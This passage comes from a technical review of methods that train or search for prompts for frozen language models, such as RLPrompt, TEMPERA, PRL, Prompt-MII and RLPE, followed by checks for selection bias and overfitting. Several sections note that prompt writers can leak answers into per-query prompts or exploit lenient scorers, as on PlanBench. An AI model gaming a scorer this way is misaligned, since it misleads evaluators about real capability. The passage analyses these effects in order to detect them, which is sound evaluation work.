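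Fine-tuning did poorly on tasks with two classes, where it had only 32 training examples. But on four other tasks, three of which had six to 14 classes, it averaged 84.1%, compared with 68.0% for RLPrompt. *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2024) suggests that having many classes makes learning harder because the reward does not directly reveal the right label.

The search also takes a very large number of rollouts. A five-token run lasts 12,000 steps with 16 prompts each, or about six million rollouts if every prompt is scored on all 32 training reviews, as Deng and colleagues describe. With RoBERTa this took at most about four hours on one graphics card, but it would be very expensive with a large commercial model. When Diao and colleagues reran RLPrompt with a limit of 8,000 calls to RoBERTa-large, it averaged 43.3 on their eleven tasks, above hand-written prompts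 (36.4) but below their own method (45.8).

### Text style transfer

For style transfer, the reward was the sum of two automatic scores, one for preserving the content and one for matching the target style, so training needed no example rewrites. The main test measure multiplied each sentence's content, style and fluency scores, then averaged the products across sentences.

On Yelp reviews with GPT-2 XL, RLPrompt's five-token prompts averaged 61.4. Five random tokens scored 34.7, three hand-written prompts averaged 53.4, and DiRR, a method that fine-tunes GPT-2, scored 59.6. But the best hand-written prompt, which introduced the review with "Here is some text" and then announced a more positive or more negative rewrite, scored 62.3. RLPrompt therefore found good prompts without human effort, but it did not show that GPT-2 could do better than it does with a well-chosen ordinary sentence.

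All these scores also include help from sampling. For every prompt, the researchers generated 32 rewrites and kept the one with the highest reward.

### Ungrammatical prompts that work on other models

Many of the learned prompts were gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" for style transfer. When Deng and colleagues restricted the policy to tokens that GPT-2 considered likely, it wrote more natural prompts, like "I love my life (", but the average score fell from 61.4 to about 46.7. Good prompts can be readable, since the best hand-written one was an ordinary sentence, but the restricted search failed to find anything comparable.

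The gibberish prompts often worked on models other than the one used in training. The table gives SST-2 accuracy in per cent for two-token prompts, averaged over five runs. Each row is the model used to train the prompt, and each column is the model tested with it.

| Trained on | RoBERTa-large | GPT-2 Large | distilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| distilRoBERTa | 77.2 | 59.8 | 65.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 89.9 | 87.8 | 67.7 |
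| RoBERTa-large | 90.7 | 78.8 | 68.8 |
| distilGPT-2 | 82.5 | 75.4 | 72.2 |
| GPT-2 Small | 86.7 | 83.8 | 66.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 90.5 | 85.5 | 72.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 87.8 | 88.1 | 65.5 |

Prompts trained on GPT-2 Medium did almost as well on RoBERTa-large as prompts trained on RoBERTa-large itself, although RoBERTa fills in blanks and GPT-2 continues text. Deng and colleagues conclude that one could train a prompt on a small model and use it on a larger one, but the results only partly support this. On RoBERTa-large, prompts from the two smallest models did not beat the hand-written prompt, which scored 82.8%. Prompts from distilRoBERTa scored 59.8% on GPT-2 Large, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

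### TEMPERA and prompts edited for each query

RLPrompt's classification prompts are the same for every question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TEMPERA*, train a policy that starts from a readable prompt and edits it separately for each query. An edit can

- swap, add or delete phrases in the instructions,
- exchange or reorder the worked examples, or
- change the label words, for example from "positive" and "negative" to "great" and "terrible".

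In TEMPERA, the state consists of the task model's internal activations for the current prompt and query, plus the earlier edits, which help the policy avoid undoing them. A score compares the log-probability of the right label with that of the best wrong one, and the reward for an edit is the change in this score. If two edits move the score from 1 to 3 and then to 2, their rewards are +2 and −1. These add up to +1, the difference between the first and last scores, so the policy gets feedback after each edit but is still trained to produce the best final prompt. Like RLPrompt, TEMPERA normalises rewards for each example, because some queries are so easy or so hard that no edit matters much.

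On RoBERTa-large, TEMPERA scored 91.9% on SST-2, 91.1% on CR and 85.5% on AG News. It beat the five-token version of RLPrompt on CR and AG News but not on SST-2. TEMPERA also had a pool of 16 extra labelled examples to use in its prompts.

To isolate the effect of per-query editing, Zhang and colleagues trained a version that was not given the query and so produced one prompt for the whole task.

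| Prompt | SST-2 | MR (film reviews) | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 82.8 | 80.9 | 76.9 |
| TEMPERA, one prompt for all queries | 92.0 | 87.4 | 81.3 |
| TEMPERA, edited for each query | 91.9 | 88.2 | 84.3 |

Most of the improvement came from finding a better general prompt. Editing for each query added three points on AG News, less than one on MR and nothing on SST-2.

In return, each query takes more computation. With the limit of eight edits, the task model may have to run nine times instead of once. The policy also needs the model's internal activations, which commercial interfaces usually don't provide.

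Per-query editing also makes the score harder to interpret, because some of the gain might come from the policy rather than the task model. A fixed five-token prompt cannot contain the answer to each question, but TEMPERA's policy receives activations for the query and has been trained on labelled examples. It could in principle predict the answer itself and choose edits that steer the task model towards it.

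### Why researchers moved to language models as prompt writers

Token-level policies struggle with long prompts. Choi and colleagues trained PIN, an improved version of RLPrompt, to write descriptions of images. Scores rose as length increased to 32 tokens but fell at 64 and 128, a drop they attribute to the rapid growth in the number of possible prompts. Instructions for current chat models are often longer than that.

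Choi and colleagues also trace some of the gibberish to RLPrompt's design. In their version, the trained network outputs 768 numbers, from which a fixed output layer computes values for 50,272 tokens. 768 numbers are too few to set every value accurately, and training corrects the values of improbable tokens least. Those values can end up far too high, so the policy keeps trying those tokens. PIN ignores about 80% of the vocabulary at each step and gives zero probability to low-valued tokens among the rest. This raised average accuracy on seven classification tasks from 81.6% to 82.8% and made the prompts more natural, though not reliably grammatical.

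A full language model also composes a prompt one token at a time, but it largely avoids this problem because it can write sensible instructions before reinforcement learning begins. *StablePrompt* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used an anchor model to control how fast the prompt-writing model changed during training, so that it stayed fluent. *PRL* trained its prompt-writing model with GRPO.

Some recent work still trains small token-level policies. In 2025, Patel and colleagues used RLPrompt with distilGPT-2 as the task model and added a penalty for unnatural text. Accuracy on SST-2 fell from 81% to 71%, and the prompts, such as "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", still made little sense.

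Other researchers have kept the small policy but given it units larger than a token. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPS*, criticise RLPrompt for its heavy computation and lack of variety. Their policy picks a complete prompt from a fixed pool at each turn of a conversation, to get users to share information they might otherwise withhold. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) has two settings. The first keeps RLPrompt's basic objective, and the policy receives no context and learns a single prompt for all questions. In the second, the policy reads a description of the task and adapts the prompt to it.

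## Training a language model to write prompts for another model

When the prompt writer is a full language model, training only has to shift it towards instructions that help a particular task model. Most of the methods below do this with GRPO, the policy-gradient method that Agrawal and colleagues used to train a task model's weights. Here GRPO changes the prompt writer's weights, and the task model stays frozen.

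### How GRPO trains a prompt writer

Each training step has four parts:

1. Give the prompt writer its input, such as a task description, and sample a group of prompts.
2. Run the task model on the same questions under every prompt. Its accuracy under a prompt is that prompt's reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward to get the prompt's advantage.
4. Change the writer's weights so that prompts with positive advantages become more probable and prompts with negative advantages less probable.

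Suppose four prompts earn rewards of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.65. The mean is 0.50, so the advantages are −0.10, −0.05, 0 and +0.15. The update makes the prompt-writing model less likely to produce the first two prompts and more likely to produce the fourth. The third has no effect on the update.

Apart from a constant factor, this is the update that Diao and colleagues used for their table of word probabilities. Every token in a prompt gets the same advantage, so a single update cannot distinguish useful sentences from useless ones in the same prompt. But over many groups, useful sentences appear more often in the high-scoring prompts.

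Many versions, including those in *LODESTAR* (2026) and *Prompt-R1* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example the standard deviation is 0.094, so the advantages become −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. As in RLPrompt, the division makes small differences count as much as large ones. Gao and colleagues leave the division out.

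GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the writer. Once a token's probability has risen by a set margin, say 20%, raising it further brings no more benefit in that update. Some versions add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which helps keep the prompts fluent.

The rewards are noisy. If each prompt in the example answered 20 questions once, each reward would have a standard error of up to 0.11, and the fourth prompt might have scored well by chance. If every prompt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the writer learns nothing from that group.

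### Rewriting a starting prompt

In *PRewrite*, Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues (2024) trained Google's PaLM 2-S to rewrite a plain starting instruction. They used PPO, an older method that trains a network to predict the reward and compares each reward with that prediction instead of a group mean. With a frozen copy of PaLM 2-S as the task model, accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems rose from 29.9% to 53.6%. On SST-2's film reviews, where there was little room to improve, it rose from 96.3% to 96.6%.

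The GSM8K gain reflects the weakness of the starting prompt, which was little more than the word "SOLUTION", as much as the quality of the rewritten one. With the larger PaLM 2-L as the task model, the rewritten prompt scored 83.8%, compared with 37.0% for the starting prompt. Reinforcement learning still did not beat the best search result on that model. Promptbreeder, an evolutionary search that trains no weights, had reached 83.9%, and OPRO had reached 80.2%.

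The score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, rose from 24.1% to 30.2%. The rewritten instruction limited answers to 15 words and added an invented example with a two-word answer. Since scoring required an exact match, some of this gain probably came from shorter answers rather than better recall.

*PRL* also starts from a basic task prompt, but its prompt-writing model reasons about the task before writing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct served as both the prompt writer and the task model. The reward gives points for correct answers, valid labels and a properly formatted prompt. On seven classification tasks, PRL's prompts averaged 82.1%, compared with 78.3% for the better of two sets of human-written instructions and 81.1% for the best competing search method.

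Much of that gain depended on selecting the best prompt from throughout training. At regular intervals, PRL tests a sample of the writer's prompts on validation questions and keeps the best one so far. When the researchers chose only among prompts from the end of training, the average fell to 79.5%, which removed about two thirds of the lead over the human-written instructions.

Training still seems to have found prompts that plain sampling missed. Partway through, the prompt-writing model began to add worked examples it had made up, such as short film reviews with labels, although the reward did not specifically encourage examples. The researchers also sampled 100 prompts from a Qwen model that had ten times as many weights but had not been trained to write prompts, and picked the one that did best on validation questions. They ran this comparison only on Subj, where the task model sorts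 sentences into subjective and objective, and that prompt scored well below PRL's.

### Writing from labelled examples

In StablePrompt, the writer is given a few random questions with their answers and a general request for an instruction. Kwon and colleagues train it with PPO and keep an "anchor", a saved copy of the writer that has done well. At set intervals they compare the writer with the anchor. If the writer is clearly better, it becomes the new anchor, and if it is clearly worse, training returns to the anchor. Between checks, a penalty keeps the writer close to the anchor. Because the anchor is replaced as the writer improves, the writer can still move far from the original model in small, tested steps.

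With Gemma 7B both writing the prompts and performing the tasks, StablePrompt averaged 76.4% on six classification tasks, compared with 70.1% for APE and 65.2% for hand-written prompts. Kwon and colleagues reported the best test score among the five prompts with the highest rewards, which inflates the result somewhat. Chen's later comparison weakens the case for training more, because a frozen prompt writer did just as well as a trained one on a group of standard classification tasks.

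These methods train a new writer for every task. Xiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-MII*, instead trained one writer on 3,430 classification datasets to write an instruction for a new dataset in a single pass. The reward was the task model's F1 score, averaged over the classes, on 20 questions withheld from the writer. They tested the writer on 90 other datasets. The table shows average F1 scores with Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the task model.

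| Prompt | 20 labelled examples | 100 labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| List of labels only | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| All the examples, pasted in | 0.406 | 0.430 |
| Instruction from the untrained writer | 0.343 | 0.336 |
| Instruction from the trained writer | 0.433 | 0.405 |

From 20 examples, the trained writer model produced instructions that worked as well as pasting 100 examples into the prompt, and they took about 900 tokens instead of 11,500. But giving the writer model more examples did not help. With Qwen2.5-7B as the task model, pasting in 100 examples scored higher than the instructions did, at 0.482 against 0.424.

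The trained writer also beat GEPA, which scored 0.299 with 100 examples and needed about 150 model calls per dataset. But the untrained writer beat GEPA too, so part of that lead came from the request Xiao and colleagues gave the writer rather than the training. GEPA requires a model to reflect on its own errors, and they suspect that models of this size are too weak to learn much from doing so.

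An instruction written from labelled examples can contain information that the task model lacked. The trained writer's instructions gave specific criteria and keywords for each label, and many of these datasets have label boundaries that nobody could guess from the label names. A higher F1 score with these instructions shows that the task model can apply such rules, but doesn't show that it had them before it was given the instructions.

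### Writers that run on every query

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, used GRPO to train small models that write separate advice for each question. In one version, the task model drafts an answer, the small model comments on the draft, and the task model revises it. The table shows two of their tasks. The first is working out a person's tax from a profile and the official instructions. The second is translating from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, scored by how closely the letters match a reference translation.

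| Task and task model | No advice | Untrained writer | GEPA | Trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 76.8 |
| Kalamang, GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 45.8 |

The same tax writer raised the accuracy of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, from 67.2% to 85.6%, though on only 25 test questions. On Kalamang, the stronger model was GPT-5, and it gained much less, from 46.2 to 47.8. Asawa and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 already having most of the knowledge that the advice supplied to GPT-4o mini. If so, much of GPT-4o mini's gain came from what the writer had learned about Kalamang from 200 training sentences.

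In another of their experiments, each of several invented users preferred reviews of a particular length, which could be learned only from the reward. The trained writer learned these lengths and passed them on to the task model, which had no other way of knowing them. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with no such hidden information, advice did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance.

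In Prompt-R1, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to question a larger model over several turns and then give the final answer itself. Training rewarded the content of a response only if every turn had the right format. With GPT-4o mini as the larger model, average exact-match accuracy on six question sets rose from 34.9% to 44.0%.

They also ran the small model without the larger one to see what each model contributed. The table shows exact-match accuracy as a percentage. DAPO is a set of hard mathematics problems.

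| System | GSM8K | DAPO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 83.6 | 18.8 | 33.6 |
| Small model without GPT-4o mini | 95.3 | 25.0 | 21.9 |
| Both together | 97.7 | 26.6 | 44.5 |

On the two mathematics sets, the small model alone achieved about 80% of the gain, so very little of that gain can be credited to hidden ability in GPT-4o mini. On HotpotQA, the pair did much better than either model alone, so the small model may well have drawn out facts that GPT-4o mini would not otherwise have used.

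A prompt-writing model that sees each question can solve it and put the answer in the prompt. *GPS* (2025) describes such a model and discourages these leaks by having a judge model check its prompts for the answer during training. Before attributing a gain from per-query prompts to the task model, an evaluator should at least measure how well the writer model answers the questions by itself.

### RLPE: one prompt from ten attempts

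Singhal and colleagues designed RLPE so that the writer is shown how the task model fails but does not have to run on every query. The writer is given ten traces and produces one prompt for the whole benchmark. Each trace contains a question, the task model's reasoning and answer, whether that answer was correct, and the right answer. The writer also gets a description of how the scorer extracts answers.

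Singhal and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-9B to write prompts for gpt-oss-20b, which ran at its low reasoning setting. They trained a separate writer for each of three benchmarks: Enigmata's puzzles, PlanBench's block-stacking problems, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a varied set of hard reasoning questions. Each of the 50 training steps used 32 groups of eight prompts, for a total of 12,800 prompts. They call each prompt a rollout, but scoring every prompt once on ten questions takes about 128,000 runs of gpt-oss-20b.

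The reward was the task model's accuracy on the same ten questions that the writer had just seen with their answers. The writer could have earned a high reward by copying those answers into the prompt, but this would not have raised the test scores, which come from different questions. With so few questions per prompt, each reward could have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. To strengthen the signal, the researchers removed training questions that the task model answered correctly no more often with good prompts than with weak ones, which cut some training sets by up to half.

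Each writer produced ten prompts from ten different sets of traces, and the table gives the prompts' average accuracy in per cent. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-opus-5, two leading models of mid-2026, wrote prompts from the same traces without any training for the task. GEPA and TextGrad used gpt-5.6-sol as their optimiser model. JustLogic, which tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from given premises, was not used in training. For the other benchmarks, the figures in the first two rows are derived from the gains that Singhal and colleagues report.

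| Source of the prompt | Enigmata | BBEH | PlanBench | JustLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 | 48.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, untrained | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, trained (RLPE) | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 53.0 to 54.4 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| claude-opus-5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| GEPA | below 51.6 | below 27.5 | 50.8 | 65.5 |
| TextGrad | below 51.6 | below 27.5 | 51.5 | 58.4 |

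On Enigmata and BBEH, a model with nine billion weights wrote better prompts than much larger models and both searches. The searches had an advantage, since each chose its final prompt on the full validation set, while the RLPE scores are averages with no selection. On PlanBench, claude-opus-5 was well ahead. On JustLogic, all three trained writers beat the untrained one by three to four points, which suggests that some of what they learned was general. GEPA still beat them by at least 11 points.

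On PlanBench, a prompt can also do part of the task. Singhal and colleagues trained on a version that accepts any valid plan. Many of the prompts from gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5 told the task model to put every block on the table and then build the goal from scratch, a procedure that always works on that version, so the task model only had to follow it. The scores in the table come from a stricter version that accepts only the shortest plans. On that version, scores fell by 23.0 points for gpt-5.6-sol and 20.3 for claude-opus-5, compared with 15.9 for RLPE, whose prompts had not used the procedure.

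### Revising prompts

RLPE trains the writer only to write prompts from scratch. To test whether it could also revise them, Singhal and colleagues gave the trained writer, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5 the ten prompts from the untrained writer, with new traces showing how the task model did under each one. On Enigmata, the trained writer's revisions raised scores by 9.6 points on average, compared with 2.8 for gpt-5.6-sol and 2.0 for claude-opus-5. On BBEH, all three models' revisions raised scores by between 4.2 and 4.7 points.

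The revised prompts still scored below those the trained writer produced from scratch, at about 50% against 51.6% on Enigmata and 24% against 27.5% on BBEH. The trained writer may therefore have been replacing weak prompts with its usual kind more than diagnosing their faults. When the models revised their own prompts, nearly all gained less than three points. The exception was the untrained writer on PlanBench, which gained about nine from a very low starting score.

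### Writing for other task models

Singhal and colleagues then had the Enigmata writer use traces from five models it had not trained with to produce prompts for each. The table shows the change from the default score in percentage points.

| New task model | Average of ten prompts | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 | |
| gpt-5-nano | +1.2 | +8.5 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | −1.7 | |
| gpt-5.4-nano | −2.7 | |
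| gemma-4-26b | −3.4 | +2.8 |

The skill carried over well to a model six times larger from the same family, but the prompts slightly lowered the average scores of three of the four other models. The best-of-ten figures are too high because the researchers picked the best prompt by its test score. With 565 test questions, luck alone could put the best of ten equally good prompts about three points above their average. The gain on gpt-5-nano is too large to be explained by luck, but the 2.8-point gain on gemma-4-26b could easily be noise.

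These results suggest that the writer learned what helps gpt-oss models in particular. Showing it traces from a new model is meant to let it adapt, but this did not reliably correct for the specialization.

### Do the prompts mainly make the model reason longer?

Singhal and colleagues chose their benchmarks partly because gpt-oss-20b did much better on them when it reasoned for longer. With the default prompt, raising the reasoning setting from low had to improve accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points or more. They believed prompts work mostly by guiding reasoning. They then trained and tested at the low setting, where a prompt could raise accuracy by many points just by getting the model to reason for longer.

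The sizes of the gains fit this reading. RLPE added 16.8 points on Enigmata and 12.2 on BBEH, about the minimum gain from extra reasoning effort that a benchmark needed to qualify. It added 41.4 points on PlanBench, far above that minimum, but extra reasoning effort may also have added far more than the minimum there. So this larger gain doesn't show that the prompt did anything beyond what extra reasoning would do.

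The wording fits too. A prompt that the writer produced while training on BBEH includes these lines:

- "Do not skip intermediate steps."
- "Do not lower your effort based on the apparent complexity of the prompt."
- "You are strictly forbidden from using words or phrases indicating uncertainty."

It also requires the model to list and check the clues in long puzzles, verify its answer once, and finish with a line in the format the scorer needs. Apart from the formatting instruction, nearly all of it directs the model to work longer and more carefully. It contains no facts about any particular question.

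The transfer results only partly support this explanation. It predicts the gain on gpt-oss-120b, which also ran at low effort, and the lack of a gain on claude-haiku-4-5, which had a reasoning budget of 32,000 tokens and so depended less on the prompt to make it reason at length. But gpt-5.4-nano and gemma-4-26b also ran at low effort, and they did slightly worse on average. Either the prompts did not make them reason for much longer, or longer reasoning did not improve their results.

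Extra reasoning therefore probably caused much of the improvement on Enigmata and BBEH, but how much is unknown, because Singhal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort only under the default prompt. Running the default prompt and one learned prompt at low, medium and high effort, and counting the tokens each time, would mostly settle this. On Enigmata's 565 test questions, that takes only 3,390 responses. If the learned prompt's lead disappears at medium effort, then raising the effort setting would have achieved most of the same gain. The comparison at high effort is less reliable, because gpt-oss-20b often reached its token limit before finishing.

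Even if effort explains the whole gain, the prompt showed that the frozen model could solve these problems. But the low default score would then be mostly due to the effort setting, and a developer who already runs the model at higher effort should expect the prompt to help less.

### When training a writer is worth it

Training takes far more computation than most searches. One RLPE run used five high-end graphics processors for 9 to 14 hours, and *PRL* used two older ones for 48 hours per task. GEPA, a search method, averaged about 4,000 rollouts per task in Agrawal and colleagues' main tests, roughly a thirtieth of RLPE's 128,000. With a commercial task model, every rollout also costs money. Asawa and colleagues estimate that training on 200 questions for 20 passes, with eight pieces of advice per question, would take 32,000 calls, costing thousands of dollars with a model like GPT-5,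 so they trained with cheaper task models.

For a single task, a search is usually the better first step, particularly if a strong optimiser model is available. On JustLogic, for example, GEPA's search on the task itself beat a writer trained on other tasks. Training makes more sense when the task model takes little compute to run, a program can score the answers, and there are about a thousand questions to learn from. It also makes sense when one writer will serve many tasks, as in *Prompt-MII*, where a new instruction takes one call instead of a new search.

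As with the elaborate searches that Chen tested, a developer should see how well an untrained writer does with the same inputs and many tries before training one. Singhal and colleagues compared averages of ten prompts, so the trained writer's 11-point lead on Enigmata doesn't show how the best of several hundred prompts from the untrained writer would have done. Testing those prompts requires no training and could save the cost of a training run.

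## Checking that a gain is real

A prompt can score highest in a search by chance, because it works only on the questions used in the search, or because it exploits the scorer. The score alone doesn't reveal which of these happened, so each needs its own check.

### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose a search tests 20 prompts that all have a true accuracy of 60%, and scores each on a separate set of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will appear to score about 69%, a nine-point gain due entirely to selection bias (the winner's curse).

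Most searches score every prompt on the same questions. This reduces the bias, because an easy or hard set of questions shifts all 20 scores together. Only questions that some prompts get right and others get wrong can separate the prompts. If the prompts' successes were unrelated, any two would differ on 48% of the questions. If they differ on only 12%, the noise separating their scores has only a quarter as much variance, and the best prompt appears to score about 64.6%.

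A fresh test set removes the bias, because luck on the old questions does not carry over to new ones. This works only if the experimenter chooses the prompt before testing. Testing five finalist prompts and reporting the highest score turns the test questions into another validation set, so the result is no longer an elicited score.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the bias in the validation gains from GEPA, a search method that revises prompts based on the task model's failures. They used Qwen3.5-4B as the task model, and each search used about 1,000 scored runs and 16 validation questions. The table compares the gain on those questions with the gain on 600 new ones, in percentage points. In TREC, the model sorts questions by type, and in Banking77 it sorts bank customers' requests.

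| Task | Gain on validation questions | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most three points. But the larger set did not help GEPA find better prompts, because scoring each candidate used more of the budget and left fewer runs for revisions. These results concern validation scores, so they do not undermine the gains that Agrawal and colleagues reported for GEPA on separate test sets.

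A search that keeps any revision with a higher score can make the prompt worse while the measured score rises. Suppose a revision lowers true accuracy by five points and the comparison has a standard error of five points. The revision will still score higher about one time in six, with an average apparent gain of 2.6 points in those cases. Harmful revisions are common. When Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites after the first improved on the instruction they replaced.

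To correct the bias in reported gains, Hu and Tang score the starting and final prompts on 64 questions kept out of the search. In their loops that used 16 questions to select prompts, this removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

### Comparing a gain with chance

If a study has already scored all its candidates on the test set, the experimenter can still estimate how large a gain chance would produce. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, do this as follows:

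1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original questions, allowing repeats, and use it for every prompt.
2. Compute each prompt's gain over the default on this set and subtract its gain on the original set. This simulates a case where no prompt is truly better.
3. Record the largest result.
4. Repeat thousands of times and average the recorded values.

They applied the method to prompts for detecting toxic comments, where the score was the model's lowest accuracy across eight identity groups. The best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 expected by chance. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, more than the 1.4 expected by chance.

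A rougher estimate of the gain expected from chance needs only the candidate count and the spread of the differences between two prompts. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice placed before each question, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the task model. On MATH-500, SkillOpt tested 20 edits on 50 questions. The per-question differences between the starting and final text had a standard deviation of 0.24, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points. Multiplying by 1.87, the expected maximum of 20 standard normal draws, gives an expected chance gain of 6.3 points. SkillOpt gained 6.0 points in the search but only 0.4 on the test.

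GEPA also gained 6.0 points in its search on MATH-500, although this score combined accuracy with format and reliability. The search had fully scored only three candidates, on 100 questions. In a simulation of pure chance, the best of three candidates gained more than 4.9 points only one time in twenty. On 250 test questions, GEPA's prompt raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%. The strength of the evidence from a given search gain therefore depends on how many candidates were compared and how many questions were used to score each one.

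When questions are too scarce for a separate test set, an experimenter can repeatedly split the available ones, using one half to choose among finished prompts and the other to score the chosen prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this method and compares it with reporting the winner's score on the questions that selected it. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, that score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value. Some of the difference may exist because the winner really is better than the other prompts on the shortlist, since the reference value gives them all nearly equal weight.

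### How far a prompt can overfit

Selection bias can inflate the score of even a fully general prompt, whereas an overfitted prompt contains something that helps only with the search questions, such as a special case copied from one of them. For a discrete prompt, a short calculation gives an upper bound on how much it can overfit.

Take a single prompt fixed in advance and score it on n independent questions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L prompts of L tokens. The probability that any of them exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is therefore at most V^L × exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

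gap ≤ √((L ln V + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With probability 1 − δ, this holds simultaneously for every prompt of that length, including the one the search picks. For L = 10, V = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 7.5 points at n = 10,000. At n = 200 it is 53 points, so a prompt that scored 90% in the search is guaranteed only 37% on new questions, which is below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes/no task. A 500-token instruction has a bound of 52 points even with 10,000 questions.

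The formula also shows why a test set is useful. If only one prompt is scored on the test set, the term L ln V disappears, and 200 fresh questions are enough for a bound of 8.7 points.

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, tightened the bound by no longer treating all prompts as equally likely. They let a language model, LLaMA-7B, assign each prompt p a probability P(p) and used

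gap ≤ √((−ln P(p) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)).

A token to which LLaMA assigns a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the numerator, instead of the 10.8 it adds under the simpler formula. For ten such tokens, the bound falls from 7.5 points to 4.3 at n = 10,000, and from 53 to 29 at n = 200. Unnatural prompts get weaker guarantees because their probabilities are low.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the bound on image classification rather than language tasks. They used two versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and wrote a separate prompt for each class of image. The table gives error rates in per cent for the larger version, L-14.

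| Images | Actual test error | Simple bound | Bound with LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.0 | 47.1 | 26.6 |
| ImageNet (hand-written prompts) | 25.6 | 44.8 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 images per class | 13.8 | 167.5 | 63.4 |

The bounds assume that CLIP was not trained on these images, which the researchers could not verify. They also tried to make the search overfit by giving some training images random labels. Accuracy on the training and test images fell together, so the prompts evidently could not memorise the wrong labels.

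Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, extended the approach to a language task, detecting hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They described the task to the model that assigns the probabilities, which made relevant prompts more likely, and had the search minimise the error bound. With 160 examples, the search found "Is this hate speech?", which had a bound of 46.8%, a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 11.2%. A search for accuracy alone found a longer prompt with a lower training error (8.7%) but a higher test error (14.1%). The theory helps to explain why short, natural prompts overfit little, but it cannot replace a test set, because a bound of 46.8% is barely better than the 50% error expected from random guessing.

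A more direct check is to compare gains on the training questions with gains on new ones. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports that GEPA raised scores, measured from 0 to 1, by 0.090 on the 24 questions it had trained on and by 0.112 on 96 new questions about the same topics. The gain therefore did not come just from memorising the training questions. But a prompt that overfits to the topics would also pass this check, so a stricter test needs topics that the search never used.

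### Same-day comparisons and collapsing searches

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, treat every optimised prompt as a hypothesis and require it to beat the unoptimised one under the same conditions. Their main task model was Alibaba's qwen3.8-flash, and their three main tasks were financial analysis, extracting data from contracts, and mathematics. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 using a fixed set of rules.

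Yang and Li always ran the default and optimised prompts on the same day. When they repeated a run with an unchanged prompt, the score moved by up to 0.007 within a day and by 0.028 between days. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one prompt scored 0.873 and then 0.650 48 hours later, a drop they attribute to a change in the provider's service. Testing the default prompt on the low-scoring day and an optimised one on the high-scoring day would have produced a false gain of 22 points. They also found that a commercial gateway had silently switched to another model in five of their tests, so they began recording the model name returned with every response.

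They compared four kinds of optimiser:

- a search that treats the prompt as a set of slots, such as role, examples and output format, and changes one at a time,
- a version that chooses the changes using a profile of the model's weaknesses,
- GEPA, and
- ESPO, which groups rewrites by strategy and selects among them by resampling.

None of the methods produced a significant gain on qwen3.8-flash. GEPA added 0.0024 on the financial task, well within the noise. When the slot search started from the plain prompt, it ended within 0.001 of the default on all three tasks.

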